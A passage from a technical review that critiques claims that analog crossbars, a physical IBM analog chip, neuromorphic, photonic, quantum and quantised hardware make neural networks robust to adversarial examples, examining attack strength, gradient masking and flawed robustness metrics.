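Tao and colleagues use their results to advise engineers who have already chosen a crossbar about which training budget to use. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with a budget of 2/255 sometimes matched or beat networks trained with larger budgets when all of them ran on the crossbar. An engineer who followed this advice would choose the training budget based on how well it performs against attackers who don't know the hardware.

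Nobody knows how much of the gain a hardware-aware attacker would remove. If the attacker removed the same proportion as in the CIFAR-10 test of an ordinary network at 1/255, a PGD gain of 5 to 10 points would shrink to between 1 and 3, while the loss of clean accuracy would remain.

To compare the crossbars with random noise, Tao and colleagues measured how far each layer's analog outputs departed from the digital ones, then added random noise with the same average and spread to the network on digital hardware. The noise gave only about half the crossbar's gain in robustness, and they conclude that random noise can't reproduce the effect. But the attacker knew about neither the noise nor the crossbar. Much of the crossbar's error is determined by the input and the weights, so an attacker who has the circuit can learn that part, but can't predict the next draw of random noise. The crossbar's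 larger gain may therefore be easier to remove.

### Training a network for imperfect hardware

Engineers can also train a network to tolerate analog device errors by simulating those errors during training. This is called *non-ideality-aware training*, also known as hardware-aware or noise-aware training. Its main purpose is to recover clean accuracy on analog hardware.

Nonideality-aware training also appears to help against attacks. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025) found a significant improvement in robustness even when training used only limited knowledge of the errors that would later affect the network. This matters because engineers can't know all of a chip's errors before programming it.

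Any protection that lies in the trained weights remains when the network runs in software, so it can be tested without analog hardware. Lammie and colleagues compared their original floating-point network with the version retrained with artificial noise, generating attacks on each network separately in software. The retrained network was more robust. Hardware noise and poor transfer cannot explain the difference, because each attack was generated and tested on the same platform with deterministic arithmetic.

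In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained networks with real hardware errors instead of simulated ones. They lowered the voltage of an Nvidia graphics processor to just short of instability, which made its arithmetic slightly unreliable, and trained three image classifiers on it. They also trained matching networks at normal voltage from the same starting weights. They attacked all the networks at normal voltage with 100 steps of PGD, generating and testing the attacks on the same digital platform with full knowledge of each trained network.

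The networks trained at low voltage were more robust on every architecture and dataset tested, with or without adversarial training. The gain in robustness was smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest of the three networks, perhaps because its many layers absorb small errors. Training at low voltage also used 34% to 39% less power.

This test avoids the main weakness of the crossbar studies because the deployed network runs without faults and the attacker has its gradients. However, PGD was the only attack, and a gradient-free one would help rule out gradient masking. The faults were also so small that Omidi and colleagues had to repeat a multiplication a billion times to measure them, and the faults barely changed the accuracy of an already trained network. Even tiny differences can grow over a long training run and lead to a different network, so several runs at each voltage would show whether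 the low voltage or ordinary variation caused the gain.

A network that tolerates hardware noise well could still fail against a small perturbation that an attacker has optimised. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes noise-aware training for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on analog chips. The method is aimed at the chip's own noise, which, unlike an attack, isn't designed to cause mistakes.

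### Same-platform attacks on other simulated hardware

Lammie and colleagues generated attacks on their software model of IBM's analog chip and evaluated them on the same model. The attacks succeeded less often there than on either floating-point network. Some robustness therefore survived a same-platform attack in this simulation too, and the physical chip gave similar scores. Unlike the crossbars of Roy and colleagues, this model includes random noise, which accounts for most of its advantage. An attack that averaged the gradient over that noise might reduce the advantage.

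They also simulated RoBERTa, a much larger network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The simulated analog hardware again made the network more robust, so the effect is not limited to small image classifiers.

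## When does the on-device attack look weaker than the transferred one?

An attacker who has the device can also try every transferred input on it, so the best on-device attack can't be weaker than a transfer attack. Still, on-device attacks look weaker in some published tests. Bhattacharjee and Panda report the clearest case, which they took as evidence that the hardware resists attack.

The experiment used simulated crossbars of three sizes, with resistance in the wires and circuits and random variation between devices. VGG8, an eight-layer image classifier, ran on these crossbars and was attacked with PGD on CIFAR-10. The table gives the adversarial loss (clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy) for images generated in software and on the simulated crossbars.

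| Budget | Software only | 16×16, transferred | 16×16, made on crossbar | 64×64, transferred | 64×64, made on crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.66 | 74.79 | 71.78 | 70.28 | 67.92 |
| 4/255 | 83.75 | 74.91 | 71.89 | 70.29 | 67.14 |
| 8/255 | 83.97 | 75.29 | 71.97 | 70.58 | 67.38 |
| 16/255 | 84.87 | 76.14 | 72.52 | 71.03 | 68.73 |
| 32/255 | 86.88 | 78.41 | 73.92 | 72.40 | 71.06 |

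Bhattacharjee and Panda interpret these numbers as extra robustness. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the loss is 83.97 in software, 75.29 on the 16×16 crossbar with transferred images, and 71.97 with images made on the crossbar. With a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, the crossbar seemed even more resistant to its own attack, by about 7 points compared with about 4 on CIFAR-10.

### The missing adversarial inputs

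Both crossbar attacks are tested on the same network and hardware, so the clean accuracy cancels out when we compare them. At 8/255, accuracy on the 16×16 crossbar was 3.32 percentage points higher under the attack generated on it than under the transferred attack. The transferred images that fooled the crossbar were within the perturbation budget, so the on-device search missed some adversarial inputs.

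An attacker with the crossbar could have used those images too. The loss under the best attack is therefore at least 75.29, and by that measure the crossbar's advantage over software is at most 8.68 points instead of 12.00. Bhattacharjee and Panda write that resilience to white-box attacks guarantees resilience to black-box attacks with a similar budget. Their crossbar results contradict this, which suggests that their white-box attack was too weak to support the guarantee.

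The on-device attack can do less damage than the transferred one even with sixteen times the budget. On the 16×16 crossbar, the on-device attack causes a loss of 73.92 with a budget of 32/255, while the transferred attack causes a loss of 74.79 with a budget of 2/255. Every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the on-device attack failed to find more damaging images that its budget allowed. The 32×32 crossbar shows the same pattern by a narrow margin, with losses of 73.36 for the on-device attack and 73.48 for the transferred one.

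### The order depends on the network and the attack

If crossbars resisted attacks generated on them, the on-device attack should look weaker in other experiments too. Bhattacharjee and Panda also tested a mixed-precision version of VGG8, in which the QUANOS method sets each layer's number of bits based on how sensitive the layer is to adversarial perturbations. They attacked both versions with FGSM on 16×16 crossbars.

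| Budget | Full precision, transferred | Full precision, made on crossbar | Mixed precision, transferred | Mixed precision, made on crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.81 | 39.06 | 21.29 | 23.85 |
| 0.1 | 48.55 | 47.38 | 23.02 | 26.51 |
| 0.2 | 57.31 | 55.68 | 25.20 | 28.72 |
| 0.3 | 61.55 | 59.47 | 26.63 | 30.00 |

On the mixed-precision network, the on-device attack is stronger than the transferred one at every budget, as theory predicts. The crossbar size, images and attack are the same as for the full-precision network, so crossbar errors do not always make on-device gradients useless.

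The small reversals on the full-precision network are weaker evidence of a failed search than the PGD results, because a transferred input can outperform a single FGSM step by chance. PGD's repeated steps should have corrected most such errors.

In *SwitchX*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) attacked binary networks, whose weights take only two values, on simulated crossbars. They call it evident that attacks made on the hardware will be stronger, because such attacks account for the hardware's errors. Their PGD results on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this, as the networks were much more robust to transferred images than to images made on the crossbar. The earlier study found the opposite for the same dataset and attack, also on a 16-layer VGG network but without binary weights.

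### What adversarial loss hides

A drop in clean accuracy can also distort the comparison between software and crossbar, because it can shrink the adversarial loss without making the network more robust.

In *SwitchX*, Bhattacharjee and Panda point out this flaw with an extreme case. A CIFAR-10 network that guesses at random is 10% accurate with or without an attack, so its adversarial loss is zero and it would count as perfectly robust.

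Whenever the adversarial loss falls, the fall has two parts:

fall in adversarial loss = fall in clean accuracy + rise in adversarial accuracy.

Only the second part helps someone under attack. Roy and colleagues report both accuracies for their simulated crossbars, so we can separate the parts. The first three rows below use their least ideal crossbar, attacked with PGD images generated on it. The last row uses the crossbar closest to ideal, attacked with images from surrogates trained on the digital network's scores.

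| Images and budget | Fall in adversarial loss | Fall in clean accuracy | Rise in adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.46 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 19.89 | 15.94 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 7.46 | 7.06 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255, surrogates | 5.68 | 7.53 | −1.85 |

On CIFAR-100 at 1/255, less than 4 points of the almost 20-point gain come from higher accuracy under attack. In the last row, the crossbar classifies fewer attacked images correctly than digital hardware does, yet its adversarial loss is still better.

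Bhattacharjee and Panda plot VGG8's clean accuracies in a bar chart, but their loss table also sets a minimum for each. Adversarial loss cannot exceed clean accuracy, so clean accuracy must be at least 86.88% for the software network and 78.41% for the 16×16 crossbar. At these minimums, transferred images at 8/255 would leave 2.91% accuracy in software and 3.12% on the crossbar. Only 0.21 points of the 8.68-point fall in adversarial loss would then come from greater robustness. The crossbar's clean accuracy may well be higher, which would make the real gain larger.

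The only clean accuracy given in the text is for VGG8 on the 32×32 crossbar with input pixels rounded to 2 bits, which reduced it to 72.89%. An attack that fooled this network on every image would cause a loss of only 72.89 points. Without the rounding, transferred PGD images caused a loss of 73.48 points at the smallest budget. The network with rounded pixels would therefore score better by this measure even if it had no robustness.

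The flaw could also affect how engineers design chips. Bhattacharjee and Panda found lower adversarial losses on larger crossbars and on crossbars whose devices had lower resistance, and concluded that greater non-ideality increases robustness. But both changes also make the crossbar's arithmetic less accurate, so adversarial loss could fall without any gain in robustness.

*SwitchX* replaces the measure with a *robustness map*. The horizontal axis shows the change in clean accuracy when the network moves from software to the crossbar, and the vertical axis shows the change in adversarial accuracy. A result is favourable if adversarial accuracy rises by more than clean accuracy falls. None of the four results from Roy and colleagues above meets this standard, although all four show a lower adversarial loss. On the map for binary networks, larger crossbars did worse than smaller ones, which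 Bhattacharjee and Panda attributed to the larger crossbars' greater non-ideality. The two studies used different networks, so the change of measure may not be the only reason they reached opposite conclusions.

### Checking whether an attack failed

Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. list simple checks that can expose a failed attack. An attack should reach full success when its budget is large enough, and it should never do less damage as the budget grows.

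The 64×64 crossbar fails this check. When the budget doubles from 2/255 to 4/255, the accuracy loss from the on-device attack falls from 67.92 to 67.14 percentage points. On 10,000 test images, the attack with the larger budget causes 78 fewer errors. Redrawing the random device variations for each test could also cause a change this small, but a careful tester would hold the draw fixed.

Bhattacharjee and Panda found that on CIFAR-100 the crossbar's adversarial loss under PGD hardly grew with the perturbation budget, and interpreted this as resilience to stronger attacks. A flat curve can also mean that the attack has already fooled almost every image, or that the search is stuck. In software, the VGG8 losses are probably flat because little accuracy remains to lose. This can't fully explain the flat curve for the on-device attack on the 16×16 crossbar, because transferred images pushed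 the loss higher. Even at 32/255, the on-device attack left the crossbar at least 4.49% accurate, whereas the accuracy of Roy and colleagues' undefended digital networks was already close to zero at 2/255.

With pixels rounded to 4 or 2 bits, the FGSM losses on the crossbar also stayed the same as the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so an attack that gains nothing from such a large increase in budget needs investigation.

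Extra steps shouldn't make an attack weaker. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. They expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps. Bhattacharjee and Panda do not report how many steps their PGD attack took, so readers can't tell whether it had converged.

Their results do pass a related check, that PGD should beat single-step FGSM. On the 16×16 crossbar, on-device PGD causes a loss of 71.78 at 2/255, while on-device FGSM causes only 39.06 at 0.05, a budget more than six times as large. The crossbar's gradients therefore helped the attacker on most images, and the search failed only on some. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a much worse failure, in which the published tests of a defence called SABRE showed higher accuracy after 100 steps of PGD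 than after one step of FGSM. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

The usual test for gradient masking is to run gradient-free attacks, which should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, both on average and image by image. Bhattacharjee and Panda ran only FGSM and PGD, so this comparison can't be made directly from their results. But Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to transferred attacks, which should succeed less often than white-box ones. Under PGD, the transferred attack succeeded more often than the on-device one at all three crossbar sizes. A next step would be to examine the images on which only the transferred attack succeeded and find out why on-device PGD failed on them.

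*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned checks like these into six automatic tests. One flags images whose gradient is zero or impossible to compute. Another flags an attack whose best loss was still improving noticeably in its last ten steps. A third detects "silent success", where the search finds an adversarial image but moves past it and returns a later image that the network classifies correctly. They found this error in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks, including ART, which Lammie and colleagues used on IBM's chip.

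Software can also weaken the transferred attack. Pintor and colleagues found that AutoAttack, a popular set of attacks, returns the original image when it can't fool the surrogate. A tester who transfers its results will unknowingly test the device on some clean images.

### Do crossbar errors hide the gradient?

Bhattacharjee and Panda explain their results by gradient obfuscation. They approximate the network's loss by the crossbar's output current, and write the real current as the ideal current minus an error γ. An FGSM attack on the crossbar then adds the perturbation

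ε · sign(∇ₓ(I_ideal − γ)),

which can point in a different direction from the perturbation computed in software. They argue that many images, pushed in this altered direction, stay on the correct side of the decision boundary.

But the altered direction is the right one for attacking the crossbar, because the crossbar's loss includes γ. Suppose an image has two values, and the gradient is (3, −1) for the ideal current and (1, −2) for the error. The crossbar's gradient is the difference, (2, 1). An attack made on the crossbar follows the signs of (2, 1) and raises the crossbar's loss by 2ε + ε = 3ε. A transferred attack follows the signs of (3, −1) and raises it by only 2ε − ε = ε. The formula therefore explains why transferred images lose strength on a crossbar, but it predicts that images made on the crossbar will do at least as well there as transferred ones.

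The formula does allow for some real protection. In the example, the same attack in software would raise the software network's loss by 4ε, so the crossbar is harder to attack even for someone who knows its errors. Crossbar errors could also make some images harder to attack by moving the decision boundary.

The simulation's design makes hidden gradients less likely. Bhattacharjee and Panda left out errors that depend on the input and converted the other errors into a new set of conductances. The simulated crossbar is essentially an ordinary network with slightly different weights, so PyTorch can compute its gradient without the approximations that a physical chip requires. Too few steps, a poor step size or flat regions in the loss could explain the missed images.

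Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021) repeat the crossbar results in a later paper, *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, and attribute the robustness mainly to hardware noise that interferes with "the creation of useful gradients". If they are right, there is reason to doubt the robustness, since attackers have often found ways around masked gradients.

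The 2021 paper applies the same idea to digital memory. Running some memory cells at low voltage causes bit errors, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues place these errors in the layers where they most improve accuracy under FGSM. They compute the attack's gradient without the errors, as an attacker unaware of the hardware would. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the errors lowered clean accuracy by 6.14 points, and that drop alone could reduce the adversarial loss by the same amount.

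### What would show real robustness

A convincing test of these crossbars would start PGD from the transferred images as well as from random points, and keep the most damaging image found at any step. The on-device attack could then never do worse than the transferred one. The tester would add steps until the result stopped changing, and run a gradient-free attack directly on the simulated crossbar. The tester would also attack the software network separately and just as thoroughly.

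The tester would then compare adversarial accuracies and report clean accuracy beside them. If the crossbar still classified more attacked images correctly than software did, its errors would probably be providing some real protection. Comparing the crossbar with a software network of equal clean accuracy would show whether software alone could provide the same protection.

Even that would not prove robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist, and Pintor and colleagues say the same of their automatic tests. A mathematical proof could guarantee that no adversarial input exists within the budget for particular images, but such proofs often require too much computation, even for networks of modest size.

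## What do tests on physical chips show?

A physical chip has errors that a simulated crossbar leaves out because nobody thought of them or they seemed too small to model. In February 2025, Lammie and colleagues published the first adversarial test of a neural network on a physical analog in-memory chip, in *Nature Communications*. Earlier teams had at most measured the noise of prototype chips and used the measurements in simulations.

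### The main comparison

The network was ResNet9, a small image classifier, and the images came from CIFAR-10. Lammie and colleagues first trained it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They then retrained it with artificial weight noise, using a standard deviation of 0.08 taken from hardware measurements. They used the retrained weights on every platform except the first.

| Platform | Clean accuracy | Adversarial inputs generated on |
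|---|---|---|
| Floating-point software, original weights | 88.42% | the same platform |
| Floating-point software, retrained weights | 87.80% | the same platform |
| Digital accelerator, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 86.56% | the same platform |
| Software model of the analog chip | 84.85% | the same platform |
| Analog chip | 84.31% | the software model of the chip |

Only the last row is a physical device. The digital accelerator is also a software model, which the researchers assumed to be deterministic.

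They ran PGD, Square and OnePixel with different numbers of iterations and perturbation sizes, which gave a grid of attack success rates for each platform. They set the upper limits by inspecting attacked images by hand and stopping before the changes altered what a picture showed. To compare the platforms, they took the rates along the diagonal of the grid, from the weakest attack to the strongest. For example, with perturbation sizes of 1, 2 and 3 and iteration counts of 10, 20 and 30, they would use three of the nine combinations: 1 with 10, 2 with 20 and 3 with 30.

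Lammie and colleagues treat this curve as the average behaviour over both settings. But it leaves out attacks with a small budget and many steps, which best show whether a small perturbation can fool the network. At the weak end of the curve, attacks have both a small budget and few steps. Attacking a noisy platform probably takes more steps than attacking a deterministic one, so a noisy platform may look robust there because the search ended too early.

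All three attacks had their lowest success rates on the chip. Their success rates were highest on the original network, followed by the retrained network and then the digital accelerator. Success rates on the chip's software model were close to those on the chip. Lammie and colleagues show the chip's success rates only as plotted curves, so readers can't calculate the exact gaps between platforms. They print success rates for the floating-point network, which, once fully trained, failed on 85.34% of eligible images under PGD with only two steps and on 64.81% under OnePixel with three pixels.

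The chip ranked first partly because its test was easier. Only the chip was attacked with inputs transferred from a software model. That model reproduces the typical size of the chip's errors but not the physical chip's particular programming errors, so an attack generated on the model can't exploit those errors.

### The attack generated on the chip

In a separate experiment, Lammie and colleagues ran PGD and OnePixel as hardware-in-the-loop attacks, generating them on the chip rather than transferring them from a digital model. They used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. They didn't run Square this way, so the chip's score under Square is based only on transferred inputs.

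Inputs generated on the chip fooled it more often than inputs generated on its software model. The main comparison therefore overstated the chip's robustness, as expected from the argument about same-platform attacks. Attacks generated and tested on the software model were slightly less effective than attacks generated and tested on the chip.

Even when the adversarial inputs were generated on the chip, attacks on it succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator with inputs generated on the accelerator. Both attacks used inputs generated on the device they targeted, so the source of the inputs no longer explains the difference.

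### How much of the advantage would survive a better attack?

The attack on the chip may have been weaker than the one on the digital accelerator. On the digital accelerator, the attacker knew the weights exactly and got the same output every time. On the chip, PGD relied on estimated weights, noisy layer inputs and a backward pass that assumed ideal arithmetic. This made the gradients less accurate, which could explain some of the chip's advantage under PGD.

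OnePixel uses no gradients, and it also succeeded less often on the chip than on the accelerator, so a poor backward pass can't be the whole explanation. This is only a partial check, because noise also hampers OnePixel unless the attacker averages over several passes, and drift during the lengthy run weakened both attacks.

One bias makes the chip look more vulnerable than it is, because the measured attack success rates include some errors that the attacker didn't cause. Suppose the chip classifies a clean image correctly on 90% of passes. If it gets the clean image right and the attack then changes nothing, the chip will still misclassify the "attacked" image 10% of the time, and the test will count that error as a successful attack.

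The chip's lower clean accuracy matters less here than in the crossbar studies. If we ignore images that an attack happens to correct, adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. If attacks succeed on 80% of eligible images on the accelerator, its adversarial accuracy is 17.3%, and the chip would match that with an attack success rate of 79.5%. If attacks succeed on just 20% on the accelerator, the chip would match it with a rate about two points lower. If attacks succeed less often than that on the chip, it classifies more attacked images correctly than the accelerator does.

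The chip's greater robustness came with a 4.11-point loss in accuracy compared with the original network. When Lammie and colleagues simulated noise on the weights alone, scaled to lower accuracy by 1% or 2.5%, robustness improved much less than it did on the chip.

The physical evidence also covers only one small network and one set of images, and the comparison uses one simulated digital accelerator design. The data and code are available only on request, which makes it harder for others to repeat the attack with more steps or with averaging.

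Lammie and colleagues reply, in effect, that their adversarial inputs were about as strong as practical access allows. Their own software recorded the inputs to every layer. An outsider would have to probe voltages on the chip or, where direct measurement is impossible, infer the values from side effects such as power use, which would weaken the attack. This is a good reason to expect few attackers to do better, but it doesn't set a limit on what the best attack could do. An attack that averaged over noise would need more time on the chip but no new kind of access.

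They also expect the advantage to shrink as engineers build more accurate analog devices, and suggest that designers could deliberately add noise to the crossbar outputs. Designers would need to test this randomised defence against an attacker who averages over the noise.

### Larger networks exist only in simulation

The language network RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, roughly thirty times as many as IBM's chip can hold, so Lammie and colleagues tested it on the software model of the chip. They also used the software model to test a larger image classifier, which had to tell apart 10,000 plant and animal species in the iNaturalist 2021 collection.

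| Platform | Clean accuracy, iNaturalist | Clean accuracy, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point, original | 60.09% | 86.20% |
| Floating-point, retrained | 59.31% | 85.72% |
| Digital accelerator | 58.27% | 82.69% |
| Software model of the analog chip | 57.66% | 81.96% |

The simulated chip was the most robust platform in both cases. Each attack was generated on the same platform it was tested on, so the simulated chip's advantage wasn't due to attacks transferring poorly to it. It is unknown whether a physical chip large enough for RoBERTa would behave the same way.

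Attacks on text pose another difficulty, because changing a word can change the correct answer. RoBERTa had to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack, GBDA, uses gradients to search for a probability distribution over altered texts, and an automatic similarity score discourages changes of meaning. In one printed example, Poirot replies "Ah, ma foi, no!" and the second sentence states that Poirot agreed. The attack replaced "no" with "mage". The original and altered texts scored 0.96 for similarity, but the change removed the word that made the sentences contradict each other. A network that no longer labels the pair a contradiction has arguably made no mistake. Such cases raise the success rate on every platform, so they affect the rates themselves more than the ranking of the platforms.

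### Spiking networks on a neuromorphic chip

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They often run *spiking* networks, in which a neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends out a pulse once the total passes a threshold. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, point out that studies of the devices in these chips often report noise or robustness without specifying what the attacker knows or can access.

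In *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) attacked a network on SynSense's Speck2b chip. The chip works with a camera whose pixels each report an event when the light on them changes. The network had to recognise hand gestures from 200 milliseconds of these events, and the attacker could add events to the recording.

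Büchel and colleagues generated all the adversarial inputs in a simulation on an ordinary computer and transferred them to the chip. On 777 recordings, the attack succeeded 93.28% of the time in simulation and 88.05% on the chip, a smaller drop than in most of the crossbar results. The successful attacks typically added about 9% more events.

The simulation and the chip differ for several reasons. The simulation divides time into short steps, while the chip handles each event as it arrives. The chip also stores weights in 8 bits and drops some events when too many arrive at once. The researchers also left out the few changes that removed events from a recording, because adding events was simpler.

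They also built *adversarial patches*, fixed bursts of events that an attacker can add to any recording to make the network report a chosen gesture. The table gives the percentage of recordings on which this worked. A random patch of the same size shows how often the network reports that gesture when it receives meaningless events.

| Gesture the attacker wants | Patch in simulation | Same patch on the chip | Random patch on the chip |
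|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 90.3 | 94.0 | 43 |
| Right hand wave | 99.0 | 89.0 | 76.8 |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7 | 35.9 | 9.0 |
| Arm roll | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 20.1 |

For four of the eleven gestures, the patch worked better on the chip than in the simulation that produced it, but the arm-roll patch almost completely failed. Most of its events came in a burst at the start, the chip couldn't process them all, and without them an arm roll looks much like a hand clap. Büchel and colleagues suggest limiting the number of events in a patch. An attacker generating the patch on the chip would have noticed the problem at the first attempt, while a tester with only the transferred patch might have concluded that the chip resists this attack.

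### Photonic processors

Photonic processors compute with light, and their analog errors resemble those of crossbars. There is little evidence on how they respond to adversarial inputs. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) calls the adversarial robustness of such hardware unexplored. It proposes a defence against attackers who flip bits in the stored weights rather than alter the inputs.

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) used a photonic co-processor as a deliberate defence. They took nine networks that others had already trained to resist attacks, added the optical component and retrained them by a method that doesn't need exact gradients. This improved robustness against four standard attacks without reducing clean accuracy. By their analysis, the gain came from the training method and from hiding the processor's parameters. According to Tao and colleagues, this kind of device applies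 a fixed random transformation, so the attacker can't compute a gradient through it.

An attacker may be able to recover the hidden parameters of an optical layer if they are fixed. Cappelli and colleagues therefore designed stronger attacks based on *phase retrieval*, which reconstructs these parameters from measured light intensities, and found that the defence remained effective. An attack generated on the reconstructed layer is still a transfer attack, with that layer as the surrogate.

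### Quantum processors

A quantum neural network is a sequence of rotations and other operations on *qubits*, the two-state units of a quantum computer. In the image classifiers described here, each rotation angle is the sum of a pixel value and a trained parameter. Measuring one qubit many times gives an average between −1 and 1, whose sign determines the class.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, trained such a network on ten qubits to tell medical scans of hands from scans of breasts. It classified 97% of the test images correctly. They computed adversarial versions on a classical computer and transferred them to the quantum processor, which misclassified every one. They note that the transfer works only on a high-quality processor, because otherwise noise could spoil the images.

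In a second task, the inputs were quantum states, which the attacker could alter by rotating each qubit slightly. Ren and colleagues optimised these rotations on the processor itself. Of the 20 states they show, 15 fooled the classifier. This result can't be compared with that of the transferred attack, which looks stronger, because the two attacks had different inputs, networks and permitted changes.

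Generating an attack is easier on a quantum processor than on an analog crossbar in one respect, because the attacker can measure gradients on the processor itself. To find how the output depends on one angle, the attacker runs the circuit with that angle increased by a quarter turn, runs it again with the angle decreased by a quarter turn, and takes half the difference between the outputs. This *parameter-shift rule* is exact apart from noise, but it needs two circuits for each input value, and the attacker has to run each one many times.

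In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this rule on 20 qubits to attack a network that distinguishes the handwritten letters Q and T. To save time, they measured the gradients for 20 images to find the 15% of pixels that mattered most, then attacked only those. These pixels accounted for about 90% of the total gradient, and ignoring the others also removed many values that were mostly noise.

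They report that the quantum network was over 64 times as robust as a classical network of similar size, and attribute this to noise in the processor. The claim depends heavily on their measure. Each image receives the score

1 / (1 + e^S),

where S is the change in the network's output, on a logarithmic scale, per unit of perturbation. A network that doesn't react to the attack at all scores 0.5. The quantum network scored 0.0089, so the classical one must have scored below 0.00014. Both are close to zero. If S were the same for every image, these scores would correspond to values of about 4.7 and 8.9, which is less than a twofold difference in sensitivity.

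A network can also become less sensitive without making fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues model the noise as a factor that shrinks the measured average towards zero. Suppose an attack moves the average from 0.8 to −0.2, and noise halves both values to 0.4 and −0.1. The output changes by half as much, but its sign still flips, so the network still makes the mistake. In this model, the same perturbations fool the network with and without noise. The researchers describe the noise as a form of gradient masking.

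To check that noise was responsible, they compared quantum and classical networks of ten sizes in a noise-free simulation. Each kind scored higher at five sizes, so neither had a consistent advantage. They then compared the simulated scores, around 0.07, with the processor's score of 0.33 after adversarial training. The processor had scored only 0.0089 with ordinary training. The classical network with 167 parameters scored 0.075 in the simulation but below 0.00014 in the main experiment, so the two tests must have been run under different conditions.

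The same study tried to measure how close its attack came to the best possible one, which none of the other tests on physical hardware did. For quantum classifiers, theory gives a minimum change that any successful attack must make. The size of a change is its *infidelity*, which is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart perfectly. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the minimum is

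½ (√p − √(1 − p))².

For p = 0.9 this is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues attacked ten inputs for each of two tasks, and the attacks reached the decision boundary with an infidelity about 0.003 above the minimum. They conclude that the attack was nearly optimal, and *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) presents the experiment as validating the theory.

But the researchers measured the infidelity on the output qubit, not on the whole input. If an attack only moves that qubit's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the qubit's infidelity is always 0.2, however much the attacker changed the input. An attack that changed the input far more than necessary could therefore come just as close to the minimum. To show that the attack was nearly optimal, they would have to measure the change in the input state.

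## Do attacks built on the full-precision model carry over to quantised devices?

Engineers usually train a network in full precision before quantising it for a microcontroller. An attacker can often obtain the full-precision network, or a similar one, and use it to generate adversarial inputs. How many of these inputs also fool the device depends on how the engineer made the quantised network and how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes each image.

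### Networks with 1 to 4 bits

In 2019, Bernhard and colleagues tested adversarial images from a full-precision CIFAR-10 network on their separately trained 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks. The table compares the networks' accuracy on these images with their accuracy under direct attack. Without an attack, the 1-bit network was 79% accurate and the others 87% or 88%.

| Target | BIM, direct | BIM, transferred | SPSA, direct | SPSA, transferred | ZOO, direct | ZOO, transferred |
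|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 6% | 26% | 0% | 23% | 73% | 83% |
| 3 bits | 11% | 38% | 0% | 38% | 76% | 76% |
| 2 bits | 6% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 83% | 84% |
| 1 bit | 66% | 64% | 16% | 64% | 56% | 77% |

ZOO's high scores come from the gradient masking described earlier. The transferred BIM and SPSA images left the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks 23% to 38% accurate, so testing with only transferred images would have overstated the networks' robustness by 20 to 38 points. The gap was wider on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where transferred BIM images left the same three kinds of network 53% to 55% accurate and direct ones left them 10% or 11% accurate.

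Bernhard and colleagues call this poor transfer and attribute it to value shift and gradient misalignment. But if we ignore images that an attack corrects, the transferred CIFAR-10 images still succeeded 57% to 74% of the time on the 2- to 4-bit networks.

Separate training could explain much of the loss. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained full-precision CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed, and transferred PGD images between them at a budget of 8/255. With Adam as the training algorithm, about 90% of the images that fooled one ResNet-18 also fooled another, compared with 49% for VGG11 with batch normalisation. VGG11's plain stack of layers is closer to the design that Bernhard and colleagues used. Half of the images transferred between two full-precision networks can therefore fail without any rounding. Bernhard and colleagues would have needed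 a second full-precision network as a target to separate the effect of rounding from the effect of training.

The 1-bit network is a clearer case of a hardware effect. Transferred images barely worked on it, but transferred BIM images reduced accuracy to 28% on a network with 1-bit weights and ordinary activations, so the difference came from rounding the activations to 1 bit. This rounding also made straight-through gradients less useful to a direct attacker. FGSM images made on the 1-bit network itself reduced its accuracy to 66%, while those made on the full-precision network reduced it to 58%.

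Attacks almost completely failed to transfer in the opposite direction. Adversarial images made with SPSA on the 1-bit network lowered the full-precision network's accuracy only from 89% to 81%.

Bernhard and colleagues tried to use poor transfer as a defence. They ran the full-precision network and the four quantised ones together on CIFAR-10, and accepted an answer only if at least four of the five agreed. The ensemble accepted an answer for 87% of clean images, and 90% of those answers were correct. When they attacked it with BIM images generated on the full-precision network, it still accepted a wrong answer for 56% of them. They acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

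### The same weights in 16 and 8 bits

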